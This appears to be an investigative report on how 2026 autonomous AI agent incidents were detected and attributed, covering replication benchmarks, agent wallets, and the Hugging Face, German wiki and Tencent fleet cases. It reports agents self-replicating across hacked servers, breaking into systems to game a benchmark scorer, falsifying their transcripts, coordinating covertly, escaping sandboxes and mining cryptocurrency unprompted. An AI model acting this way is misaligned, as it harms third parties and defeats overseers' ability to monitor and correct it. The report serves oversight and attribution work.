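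The silence of the PlugX control server was only a reason to investigate. Sekoia's ownership of the server's address established that Mustang Panda had lost the machines that called it, because nobody else could use the address. But Aimé and Meslay knew of four control servers for the worm and listed the real status of the other three as an unanswered question, so Mustang Panda might still have been running other machines.

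### How far agents can get by themselves

AISI uses RepliBench to test the separate skills that an agent would need to copy itself across the internet, including buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that banks require. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 gives results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. They were best at obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at installing copies and keeping access to the machines afterwards.

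Keeping access is the skill that matters most for survival, so the 60% figure somewhat overstates how well the models would survive. The tests also use simulated payment processors and cloud providers where possible. AISI claims only that a model that can't do all of the component tasks probably can't replicate by itself. Passing the tasks separately doesn't guarantee that a model could do them in sequence.

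A test of the sequence followed in May 2026. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research told agents to break into a server, steal its login details, copy a model and its supporting software onto it, and start the copy. They counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests. The Claude and GPT agents installed an open-weight Qwen model because they couldn't copy their own weights, which their makers keep on company servers.

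| Agent's model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success when it didn't refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

The refusals offer little protection for open-weight models, since anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. In the most striking run, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B once, on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, the copy there broke into a server in Finland, and the Finnish copy broke into one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human intervention, and the last copy was ready to continue when the researchers ended the test.

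The servers were easy targets. Each had one simple flaw and no defences, stored its login details where an intruder could find them, and had a graphics processor (GPU) powerful enough to run the model. The researchers also made the name "target-1" point to the next server at every step, so no copy had to search the internet for a victim. Air and colleagues think finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. Zhou and Freeman's work on hacked television boxes suggests that smaller models could partly overcome this obstacle.

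The experiment measured spread rather than survival. It ended before anybody revoked a password, noticed a transfer of up to 119 gigabytes or switched off a machine. The copies were also following an instruction that people had written and each copy passed to the next, so every break-in, from Canada to India, was human-directed.

Open-weight models matter most here because they can copy their own weights to other machines. In 2026 AISI found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the same lag holds for replication, open-weight models would have reached Opus 4.6's February result between June and September 2026. This extrapolates from hacking to replication, but Zhou and Freeman's October results with GLM-5.2 are consistent with it.

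Hintze's November paper, *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), tested several ways a model might reproduce, including copying and altering its own weights and training a new model on samples of its own output. Small language models could replicate and evolve, and selection improved them and fitted them to narrow niches. For a large model, reproducing by training a successor remains technically and economically infeasible. This limit offers little reassurance about survival, because an agent can survive by copying its weights file instead. It matters more for whether a population of such agents would adapt over generations. Selection can also lower a model's mutation rate, and a model, unlike any organism, can reduce its own rate to zero, after which it may stop evolving.

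METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied whether agents could keep running inside AI companies without anyone noticing. For this study, its first Frontier Risk Report, it had access to the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR also found the agents much weaker at stealth and at anticipating an adversary than at engineering, and expected sturdier deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

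No one would be directing a rogue deployment like this, but the company would be paying for its computing and, according to METR's findings, could shut it down. The deployment would be without an operator only if it escaped the company's systems and found somewhere else to run. The agents that broke into Hugging Face a few months later fit METR's description fairly well.

### What payment records show and hide

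An agent usually has to pay for somewhere else to run, unless it steals computing time. Air and colleagues estimate that renting a GPU that can run Qwen3.6-27B costs $1–2 an hour, or $720–1,440 for a 30-day month. An agent that covered this bill from its own income would meet one of the requirements for running without an operator. Investigators would like to see payments that keep the agent running, that the agent itself decided to make, and that no person funded.

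Many agents use cryptocurrency, which doesn't require a bank account. Anyone can read a public blockchain, which records each payment's amount, time, and sending and receiving addresses. Analysts can often work out that an address belongs to a particular exchange or hosting company. Spending from an address requires its private key, a secret number used to sign payments.

The signature shows that someone or something with the key authorised the payment, but not whether that was a person, a script or a language model, or whether a person told the agent to sign. The ledger also doesn't show how many copies of the key exist, because the key is a number and copying it leaves no trace. Exchanges record their internal trades in their own books, so only deposits and withdrawals appear on the blockchain.

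Card and bank records are better for identifying the account holder, because a bank normally knows who that is, but outsiders rarely see them without a court order. They are no better at showing who approved a particular payment, since a company with a customer's card details can charge the card every month without anyone doing anything.

Incoming transfers are weaker evidence than outgoing ones, because anyone can send coins to an address without the recipient's agreement or knowledge.

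### An invented wallet history

Suppose the police arrest an agent's operator on 10 January, but the agent's server stays on. An investigator traces the wallet used to pay for the server, finds that it holds $20 in a dollar-pegged stablecoin, and monitors it.

| Date | Movement | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January | $51 in, from an exchange | $71 |
| 1 February | $50 out, to the hosting company | $21 |
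| 28 February | $49 in, from the exchange | $70 |
| 1 March | $50 out, to the hosting company | $20 |
| 28 March | $52 in, from the exchange | $72 |
| 1 April | $50 out, to the hosting company | $22 |
| 14 April | $75 in, from the exchange | $97 |
| 15 April | $90 out, to an address not used before | $7 |

Up to 1 April, three explanations fit equally well. The operator may have left a prepaid balance of bitcoin at the exchange, with a standing order to sell the same quantity each month and forward the proceeds, so the amounts would vary with the price of bitcoin. A script may instead be trading at the exchange and sending on part of its gains, or the agent may be checking its balance every month and deciding how much to sell. Anyone with the exchange's records could tell these apart at once, but the public ledger shows the same withdrawals in all three cases.

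On 12 April the hosting company emails customers that it is closing the data centre. Those who want to keep their servers must pay a $90 moving fee to a new address by 22 April. The standing order can't respond to this and would just send the usual sum on 28 April, six days after the server had gone offline. The trading script would keep trading unless its author had included a rule for moving fees. But two days after the email, the wallet receives $75, enough to cover its $68 shortfall. The fee goes to the new address the next day, so something must have read the email and worked out what to do.

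The operator's brother could have made the payment. Anyone with a copy of the key would have left the same entries, so the ledger can't rule him out. The server's logs might rule him out if they show the model reading the email, calculating the shortfall and signing the payment, with no outside login in those three days. The exchange's records of where the withdrawal request came from would also help. If both point to the model, the agent made the decision.

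Even then, the agent may not be supporting itself. If the $75 came from bitcoin that the operator left behind, the agent will last only until that bitcoin runs out. To support itself, it would have to earn at least what it spends, from work or trade that no person is doing for it. The bill is also suspiciously small. Fifty dollars a month wouldn't rent a GPU for three days at the prices that Air and colleagues quote, so the agent's model, unless it is very small, must be running somewhere else. If it runs at an AI company, the company can stop the agent by closing the account, however much money is in the wallet.

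### Truth Terminal and later agent wallets

A person controlled the wallet of Truth Terminal, the best-known agent with money of its own. Andy Ayrey, a researcher from Wellington, New Zealand, built it in 2024 by fine-tuning an open-weight Llama model on conversations with a version of Claude Opus. He then gave it what the Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* calls limited autonomy to post from an account on the social network X. In July, the investor Marc Andreessen asked the bot about its goals and its need for money, and sent $50,000 in bitcoin to an address it gave him. In October, the bot's posts inspired a cryptocurrency called Goatseus Maximus, whose rise led some people to call Truth Terminal the first AI millionaire.

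Arkham (2024), a blockchain analysis company, wrote that Truth Terminal blurred the line between a script and "an active economic participant". It may well have looked like a participant on the ledger, since money arrived at an address associated with AI. But CryptoSlate's *Coinbase CEO Brian Armstrong offers AI agent Truth Terminal its own crypto* reports that Ayrey managed the wallet. For that reason, Armstrong offered on 23 October 2024 to set the bot up with its own wallet. IBM's *AI agents evolve rapidly, challenging human oversight* describes the bot as semi-autonomous, with Ayrey in an approving role.

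People made the later decisions about the money too. Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* reports that Ayrey sold the bot's holdings of another joke currency privately, on the condition that the tokens be "held responsibly". TBS Graduates' *Meet Truth Terminal* says that he often lets the bot make decisions or helps carry out those it appears to choose, and that he was setting up a foundation to look after it until governments grant AI legal status. So the bot may have had a say, but all it demonstrably did was write posts that moved other people's money, which requires an audience but not control of a wallet. Ayrey ran the project and could stop it throughout, which answers the last two of the four questions.

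More recent designs do give the agent a key. TON's *Agentic wallet contracts*, part of the documentation for a public blockchain, describes a wallet with two keys. The agent signs payments with an operator key and fully controls whatever is in that wallet, but it can't touch the owner's main funds. The owner can use a separate key to withdraw the money, replace the agent's key, or switch the agent off by setting its key to zero.

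An arrangement like this improves the evidence in one respect, because a payment signed with the agent's key didn't need the owner's key. The agent may still have made the payment on the owner's instructions, and the owner may have kept a copy of the agent's key. An investigator can also ask whether anyone still holds the owner's key, since that person can cut off the agent's money. An agent could lose the person who controls its funds in a fairly ordinary way, if the owner dies and the owner's key is lost. The agent could then go on spending what is in the wallet, and nobody could take it back, though it still wouldn't have an income from this.

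Agents can also look for resources that nobody gave them. In *When AI Goes Rogue*, Meyer describes how engineers at a research lab affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba received security alerts about probing of their network and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. They first suspected a human intruder, but the source was ROME, an agent they were training. It had started mining without being told to and had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer.

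Mining produces money, so this comes closer to self-directed income than anything Truth Terminal did, but the lab still supplied the machines and electricity and ran the training. To show that the agent was funding itself, an investigator would have to establish who could spend the coins and find a payment for computing made with them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists unauthorised acquisition of resources and actions to avoid shutdown as warning signs. Both can occur while the operator can still shut the agent down.

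### Whether anyone has confirmed an operatorless agent

None of the organisations that measure these abilities reports a confirmed case of an agent running without an operator outside a test. AISI wrote in December 2025 that there was limited evidence of models replicating themselves outside controlled environments, and that models were unlikely to succeed at this in real conditions. Five months later, Air and colleagues demonstrated that models could replicate themselves, but suggested that current systems might lack a lasting motive to do so. METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power, except in artificial scenarios.

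All the 2026 incidents on the open internet whose source became known had an operator. OpenAI ran the agents on the German wiki. AISI ran the test that Scientific American reported on, and on 23 October it published a study of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. The untraced sites on the volunteers' lists don't count as exceptions, because failing to identify an operator doesn't show that there wasn't one.

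An agent without an operator might also be hard to recognise. Sekoia could find the abandoned copies of PlugX because they kept contacting an address that anyone could buy. The copies that Air and colleagues' agents made had their own weights and needed no outside connection to keep running, so there would be no such address to take over. The owner of a hacked machine might see a high electricity bill and a busy processor and reasonably conclude that somebody was mining cryptocurrency.

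## Three public attributions and how they were reached

The owner of that hacked machine might never learn what had been running on it. In three cases from 2026, however, outsiders published their conclusions about suspicious traces and the operator later came forward, so their reasoning can be compared with the operator's account. The outsiders were the victim of a break-in, a small research group and the volunteers of the Swarmchasers.

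### Hugging Face's account of the break-in

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system had driven "end to end". The intruder got in by uploading a malicious dataset, collected login details and spread through several groups of servers over a weekend. The company's log held more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. Staff used language models to reconstruct the order of events from the log and separate real damage from decoys. Commercial models refused to handle so many attack commands, so staff ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines.

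Outsiders had little evidence to check this conclusion against. The company disclosed many thousands of actions from short-lived sandboxes, and control servers that moved between public services, but ordinary attack software can produce both. It also thought the intruder's software resembled a harness for security research. It didn't know which model was involved or who was running it, but suspected either a commercial model tricked into ignoring its rules or an open-weight model with no restrictions. It reported the incident to the police.

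A victim's log also could not establish that agents acted "end to end", because it would not have recorded a person who picked the target on Friday and left the rest to the agents.

OpenAI itself identified the operator. According to TMTPost's *论人情世故，腾讯这批闯祸的Agent上大分了*, a Chinese article comparing several of the year's incidents, OpenAI's security monitoring detected unusual use of login credentials on an internal system on 19 July. The company linked this to Hugging Face the next day, and on 21 July it announced that the intruders were its own agents under test.

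Both of Hugging Face's guesses about the model were wrong. About 95% of the agents ran a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and nearly all the others ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model whose filters against hacking requests OpenAI had switched off for the test. Hugging Face was right that the usual restrictions were missing, but both guesses assumed a hostile operator who had removed or avoided them. The resemblance to a security-research harness was a better clue, since the agents were taking a test of hacking skills.

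Tracing the traffic might also have misled an investigator. The agents reached the internet through a sandbox they had broken into, which a customer was renting from the cloud company Modal. The sandbox's address would have led first to that customer, who was also a victim.

### What OpenAI's records showed about direction and motive

These details about the models and the sandbox come from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. The company gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another.

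OpenAI had set the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to break into a test program using one particular flaw. Under the instructions, any other method counted as a failure. But the ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into using the specified flaw. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and discovered that they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

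The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked, hoping to find records of other runs there. They could already produce the string of text that counted as proof of success, but they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts to see how they had obtained it. They wanted to get past this check, which OpenAI had never set up. Their motive would have been hard to guess from the victim's side, because an intruder who collects passwords and opens private datasets looks like a thief or a spy.

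Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised that the attack was outside their tasks but joined it anyway because they thought it would help the group. This finding supports recording the attack as undirected.

Many of the agents were nevertheless following instructions from other agents. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE followed by a number, sent hundreds of assignments. While it was active, it accounted for about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that began with it. Other agents acted as recruiters, urging agents that were low on time or budget to run experiments that could ruin their own chances, in one case with the words "please honor commit". An outsider who found only that message could easily mistake it for an operator's order, but a leaked instruction is evidence of human direction only if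 a person wrote it.

To check who had written the messages, Wijk and colleagues took 100 at random and searched the agents' transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of relevant activity on the board. A person could therefore have posted few orders there, if any, because such orders would not have matched any agent's transcript.

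Their independence had limits. OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading. One Sol agent summarised how an attacker had submitted malicious code under a harmless description, but the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

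Hugging Face reported that it cut off the intruder on 13 July, and the transcripts show the agents losing access at that time. The two companies kept their records separately, so this match is good evidence that the transcripts come from the intrusion. It doesn't depend on OpenAI's word or on Sol's reading.

### Transcripts that the agents had altered

An operator's logs aren't always enough to establish what happened, because the agents at OpenAI had worked on falsifying theirs. They found a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. In one transcript, an agent appears to run a command that should print the word "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST".

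At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained a falsified step of this kind. Wijk and colleagues expect the true number to be somewhat higher because their automated search missed several cases they knew about. At least a fifth of the agents had expressed an interest in tampering with their records. In every case the investigators saw, the agents wanted to fool the automatic scorer, and none wrote about deceiving people.

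This tampering probably did little damage to the findings. All the falsified steps the investigators found were small, obvious tests of the technique, and the preparations for them were visible in the same transcripts. The agents don't seem to have tried to alter the record of their own reasoning, where they discussed their motives. But the investigators couldn't rule out a more skilful falsification, which would have been harder to find. By 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the messages, agents had also gained administrator rights over the system that held the message board. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone had changed the messages, partly because the agents had little reason to.

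The worst change to an agent's transcript, when deciding whether a person directed the agent, would be a forged approval or the removal of a real one. The best protection is a second record that the agent can't access. For example, a command that reached Hugging Face's servers should appear in Hugging Face's log, whatever the agent's transcript shows.

### The German-language wiki

Hugging Face knew within days that something had broken in. The agents on DseWiki, a 25-year-old wiki for German-speaking programmers, went unrecognised for much longer, even though everything they wrote was public. Reuters called DseWiki a German website, but *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that it is based in Graz, Austria.

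tbreak reports that the agents first tried to edit a group of German-language wikis on 11 May, almost two weeks before they succeeded. In June a moderator was deleting their pages by the hundred, much as one would delete spam. But according to The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, nobody noticed what the posts were until late August, about two months after they had stopped. The researchers of the Nightingale collective, led by its chief executive Sydney Von Arx and the AI researcher Cormac Slade Byrd, published their findings on 4 September.

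The researchers had 18,000 messages to work with, posted under 3,700 names that the agents had chosen for themselves, according to Ars Technica. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* adds that the site had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers therefore hardly had to separate the agents' posts from anyone else's, which would have been difficult and prone to error on a busy wiki.

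The number of names is a poor guide to the number of agents. An agent can change its name or share one with others, and names are easy to misread. Even with full transcripts, Wijk and colleagues took "PHASEONE" for a project stage before learning that it was what an agent called itself.

The researchers had three main reasons to think that the agents were OpenAI's, each weak on its own. The agents described themselves as OpenAI's, but a model can be wrong about who made it, and a human prankster could make the same claim. About 98.5% of nearly 17,000 edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. OpenAI uses Azure heavily, but so do many other companies, and anyone can rent a server there.

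The third reason was that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI. Those visits may not have come from people, because AI companies also run programs that collect web pages. The agents' test may simply have ended that week.

The three clues were more convincing together, because a hoaxer would have had to arrange all of them. A hoaxer would also have had no obvious motive, since DseWiki had almost no visitors to fool. They would have written thousands of messages about test questions and then waited two months without drawing anyone's attention to them.

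The way the agents made their edits also fits the explanation. Cornelißen traces the episode to the mistaken belief that a sandbox is read-only if it allows only GET requests, the kind a browser sends to read a page. DseWiki accepted edits as GET requests too. A spammer with an ordinary internet connection would not have needed to edit this way. The edits therefore suggested a writer who could read the web but wasn't supposed to write on it, although they didn't show whose sandbox it was.

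Outsiders were less successful at working out what the agents' task had been. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company Asymmetric Security, infers that the agents had been looking up health statistics and other data, possibly in an evaluation. It bases this on traces such as a post from 21 June, which an administrator later deleted, asking for exact figures on medicines prescribed in the Australian state of Victoria. Ars Technica described the task as probably an internal test of hacking ability, which is understandable, since the agents discussed how to get out of their sandbox and impersonate moderators. The study's inference is better, because the agents would have discussed ways round their restrictions whatever the task was, but only a data task explains why they needed the prescription figures.

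OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own, but this did not establish who had visited the site in June or how much the company knew by then. If the visitors were OpenAI staff who recognised the agents, the company could have identified the agents more than two months before outsiders did. Fortune (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, asked whether the company had deliberately stonewalled Congress while answering the European Union.

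According to TMTPost, OpenAI says the wiki incident and the Hugging Face attack were unrelated, although they were similar. In both, OpenAI's agents built a message board where they shouldn't have and used a run of z's as a label. But the wiki's "ZZZ" names were meant to outlast the moderator's deletions, whereas "zz" on the package store put messages at the top of a list that agents read in reverse order. Several people at OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved in the July attack had tended to improvise message boards since at least May, which could explain the resemblance even if the incidents were unrelated.

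Incident databases may be unreliable for checking these dates, since two AI-generated OECD summaries disagree about the wiki episode. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) places it in spring 2024, while *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates its start to May 2023.

### Tracing the Tencent fleet

By October, volunteers knew to check urlquery because OpenAI's agents had often used it. The free service opens a link in its own browser and publishes a report of what happened. Security researchers use it to inspect suspicious websites. An agent without a browser can use it to visit pages it couldn't otherwise open, but anyone can then read the report.

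At a hackathon on 3 October, members of the Swarmchasers counted which websites people and programs were submitting to urlquery. They noticed an unusual number of requests for Amap, a Chinese map service owned by Alibaba. *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) traced more than 2,600 attempts to get data from Amap between 28 September and 8 October. The agents were looking for details such as which entrance most people use when they navigate to a particular zoo. When Amap blocked them, they tried other routes, including access keys that other people had left in public code.

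Few of the attempts worked. TMTPost reports that 2,599 submissions up to 5 October led to at least 35,300 requests to Amap. Only 1,676 of these, less than 5%, received a normal response, and many of those were CAPTCHA pages. The volunteers never saw the agents' instructions, but they were able to work out the questions from the agents' submitted programs because each program requested particular facts about a particular place.

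The new agents' use of urlquery is only weak evidence that OpenAI operated them. Majid and colleagues describe OpenAI's agents placing their own code in a web address and having urlquery run it, and the new agents did the same. But agents under similar restrictions can arrive at the same solution, even if they have different operators.

The evidence for Tencent was more specific. The agents' traffic passed through a system with "hysandbox" in its name. In August, Tencent had obtained a security certificate, which websites use to prove who they are, for a group of addresses containing the same word. The "hy" is presumably short for Hunyuan, Tencent's AI unit. The volunteers also checked 17 of the online drop boxes where the agents collected their results, and all of them had been set up from Tencent's cloud servers in Hong Kong. Anyone can rent those servers, so the name was stronger evidence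 because it matched a system belonging to Tencent itself.

Tencent responded on 16 October. The Straits Times' *China's Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged the agents and said it had been using them to evaluate other developers' models. Tencent denied that the activity came from its Hunyuan models and said it had found no sign of deliberate targeting or coordination. *智能体试图绕过限制访问高德地图信息？* (韦, 2026) instead reports that Tencent denied the activity came from Tencent Cloud. That would contradict the volunteers' main finding, but it is probably a reporting error, because other accounts of the same statement refer to Hunyuan.

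According to the same article, the volunteers' report had already cited people inside Tencent who described an evaluation of other companies' models. The company's statement two days later therefore made the claim official but did not independently confirm it.

### Questioning agents while they were running

The volunteers also tried asking the agents. They had published preliminary findings on 4 October, while the fleet was still active, and then found a message in one of the drop boxes that seemed to show agents had read them. They then added text to the page that an agent fetching it would see but a person wouldn't. The text advertised a free service for looking up data on the web, which the volunteers ran themselves with the help of a Claude agent. The first request arrived on 7 October, and by the next morning there were ten messages.

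Eicher and colleagues asked one agent which model it was and whether it was communicating with others. It answered neither question, saying only that it was an automated research agent whose operator was checking a public fact about a map. The volunteers then sent the data it wanted, along with a question about its surroundings. The agent thanked them and said it was in a restricted cloud sandbox, "Tencent hysandbox", with no direct internet connection. It declined to give more technical details for security reasons.

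The exchange by itself doesn't prove that the correspondent was an agent. Both replies took a little under seven minutes, long enough for a person to read a message and type an answer. As with the messages on Palisade's decoy servers, the hidden text is better evidence, because few people would have seen the offer. The requests were also about the obscure facts the fleet was already looking for.

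The agents were better placed to answer some questions than others. Any program can read the name of the system it runs on, and the volunteers had separate evidence for that name. An agent usually has to infer what its operator wants, and the answers about this conflicted. Some agents thought they were in an evaluation, while others thought they were answering a user's question. Some firmly denied belonging to a fleet, but an agent with no contact with the others could not know whether it did.

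Even the better answers were not fully independent of the investigation. An agent could find the service only by reading the volunteers' page, where the preliminary findings had already linked the fleet to Tencent. *Дослідники в США відстежують китайський «флот агентів» зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) reported that link on 7 October, before the exchange about the sandbox. An agent asked about its operator might have repeated what it had just read. Investigators who want to use such answers as evidence should keep their suspicions off the page that leads agents to the service, and ask for details they haven't published.

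Questioning also changed the activity the volunteers were observing. The agent that received the data announced that its task was complete, so the volunteers had helped one member of the fleet succeed. Any count of successes after 7 October needs a note about this.

### Why the volunteers doubted that the agents were Claude

Some of the agents identified themselves to the volunteers as Claude, Anthropic's model. About 19% of the labels the fleet attached to its urlquery submissions also contained "claude", according to TMTPost. Eicher and colleagues concluded that the agents were probably mistaken.

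One reason is that other companies' models sometimes call themselves Claude. A language model learns what to call itself from text, including text that another model wrote. Caixin Global (2026) reports that in February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of generating more than 16 million outputs from Claude to train their own models. A model trained on many answers in which Claude gave its name might well give the same name. Nobody has shown that this happened with the models in the fleet.

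The volunteers also considered a simpler explanation, that the software running the agents may have included the line "You are Claude Code" in their instructions. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent. A developer who borrowed ready-made instructions could leave that line in by accident, and almost any model would then identify itself as Claude Code.

The labels add little evidence beyond what the agents said. Eicher and colleagues found that Claude tends to put its name in a label after mentioning that name in the conversation. If other models do the same, a single mistaken belief would produce both the statement and the label. Hundreds of labels could then come from one line in the instructions, and counting them would not strengthen the claim.

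But the volunteers' conclusion is still only probable. Tencent said it was testing other companies' models, which could have included Claude, but didn't name them. Tencent's records could settle the question, and Anthropic's might too if the agents used its servers. The agents on the wiki, though, correctly said they belonged to OpenAI. An agent's statement about its maker is therefore worth recording as a lead, but it shouldn't decide the classification.

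### "Fleet" rather than "swarm"

The volunteers chose the word "fleet" because they found no evidence that the agents were coordinating. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had addressed one another by name, shared answers and assigned work. The agents looking at Amap seem to have received some of the same questions and tried similar methods, but independent copies of a model will often do that. Сизов quotes the preliminary report, which describes many parallel agents doing the same task with no sign of contact.

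This was a sensible choice of word, though the evidence for it is limited. The volunteers could search only public pages, such as urlquery reports and drop boxes. They couldn't have seen a hidden channel inside Tencent's sandbox, just as no outsider could see inside OpenAI's package store, where the agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated. Tencent was much better placed to look, and its own review also found no coordination, but it hasn't published its records.

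Tencent called the browsing unintended, but without seeing the agents' instructions, nobody outside the company can tell whether they allowed any of the workarounds. The Straits Times reports that the researchers couldn't determine whether an agent had read the data that came back or finished its task. The agent that thanked the volunteers did say that it had. Alibaba's server logs would show what Amap gave out, but the company declined to comment. It is also unclear why the activity ended on 8 October. People familiar with the matter at Tencent told TMTPost that the project had been temporary and was over, so the agents may have stopped without anyone intervening.

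### What erased records can hide

In late September, Majid and colleagues at Asymmetric Security spent 48 hours investigating other activity linked to OpenAI's agents, using only public data. The activity had targeted the Australian government and other organisations between March and September. The team found that agents had reached several test versions of websites that their owners hadn't meant to be public. Some of these had returned data, but as far as the team knew, all of it was available elsewhere. The team also found attempts to open configuration files and to make a US Department of Education database return more than it should, but no evidence that these attempts had succeeded.

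The team could not rule out that the agents had reached sensitive data, because some of their methods for getting around their sandbox left records that were erased or that outsiders couldn't open. Even where a public record shows that one attempt failed, a later attempt may have succeeded through a service that kept no public report.

Records that survive often do so by chance. A Portuguese web archive had stored some of the requests to American websites. The wiki post about Australian prescriptions survives because researchers saved a copy of a page that an administrator had deleted. The administrator was only tidying up, so a missing record does not by itself show that an agent was hiding something. Site owners would do better to save strange posts, with their times and network addresses, before removing them.

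Operators' records have gaps too. When OpenAI's containers restarted, they wiped the most recent part of an agent's transcript, and most of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received were missing a little activity. The investigators matched the transcripts against the messages and estimated that they had a bit over 90% of what the agents had done on the message board. Asymmetric's team had no second source to compare with, so it couldn't estimate how much was missing.

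When records are missing, a few dozen surviving traces may still be enough to show that an agent was acting, and even whose it was. They are much less useful for showing how much it did or what it obtained, because both depend on the missing records.

### Which evidence proved right

| Evidence | Hugging Face | German-language wiki | Tencent fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs that agents were acting | Right | Right | Right |
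| Addresses and system names | Did not identify OpenAI | Consistent with OpenAI, but not specific | Right |
| Agents' statements about themselves | None in the disclosure | Right about OpenAI | Right about the sandbox; probably wrong about Claude |
| Outsiders' view of the task or motive | Assumed a hostile attacker; wrong | Divided between a hacking test and data research | Map questions in an evaluation; right |
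| What settled the operator's identity | OpenAI's internal monitoring and announcement | OpenAI's confirmation | Tencent's statement |

Outsiders were better at recognising agents than at explaining their purpose. In the Hugging Face and wiki cases, the intruders' methods suggested criminals or a hacking exercise, but the questions the agents were trying to answer were a better guide to their purpose. The public could read those questions on the wiki and in the urlquery reports, but Hugging Face had only the intruder's commands.

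Addresses and system names were useful when they pointed to something only one organisation controlled. "Hysandbox" did, but too many operators could have been using Azure, and the hacked Modal sandbox pointed to the wrong operator.

The operators' admissions that the agents were theirs are strong evidence, because a company has little to gain from falsely claiming agents that broke into another business or spent weeks defacing a wiki. Their statements that nobody intended the conduct deserve less trust, since a company benefits from saying so. Outsiders have been able to check such a statement against internal records only for the Hugging Face attack, where the instructions and the agents' reasoning supported it. For the wiki and the Tencent fleet, "undirected" is still the more likely classification, because neither company had an obvious reason to order the conduct, but it rests partly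 on the company's word.

These three cases probably make attribution look easier than it is. In each, the operator was a large company that admitted running the agents, which a criminal would not have done. Сизов also notes that researchers have found much of this activity easily because the agents reuse the same methods and hardly try to hide.

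## Combining the evidence into a verdict

When no operator comes forward, an investigator may have only a few signs, each compatible with more than one explanation. The investigator can use Bayes' rule to combine them into a single probability, but has to estimate how likely an explanation was before anyone examined the sighting and how strongly each sign favours it.

### Prior odds and likelihood ratios

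Suppose one in 50 earlier sightings of some kind proved to be undirected and the rest human-directed. The prior odds that a new one is undirected are then 1 to 49, a probability of 2%. The likelihood ratio of a sign is how many times more probable the sign is in an undirected case than in a human-directed one. If 60% of undirected cases and 20% of human-directed cases involve activity at all hours, that sign has a ratio of 3. Multiplying the prior odds by the ratio for each sign gives the new odds.

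Suppose an account posts on a neglected wiki at all hours. It gets round a new block within a minute (a ratio of 4) and writes that nobody told it to post there (a ratio of 1.2). All these numbers are invented. The table applies them to 50,000 sightings.

| Sightings that remain | Undirected | Human-directed | Share undirected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 49,000 | 2% |
| Active at all hours (60% against 20%) | 600 | 9,800 | 6% |
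| Also adapt fast (40% against 10%) | 240 | 980 | 20% |
| Also deny having orders (60% against 50%) | 144 | 490 | 23% |

The same calculation in odds multiplies 1:49 by 3 × 4 × 1.2 = 14.4, which gives 14.4:49. The probability of an undirected agent is therefore 14.4 / 63.4, or about 23%. Although all three signs favour an undirected agent, the sighting is still more likely to be human-directed.

The ratios are small because a criminal's agent also works at night, corrects its mistakes quickly and can deny having orders.

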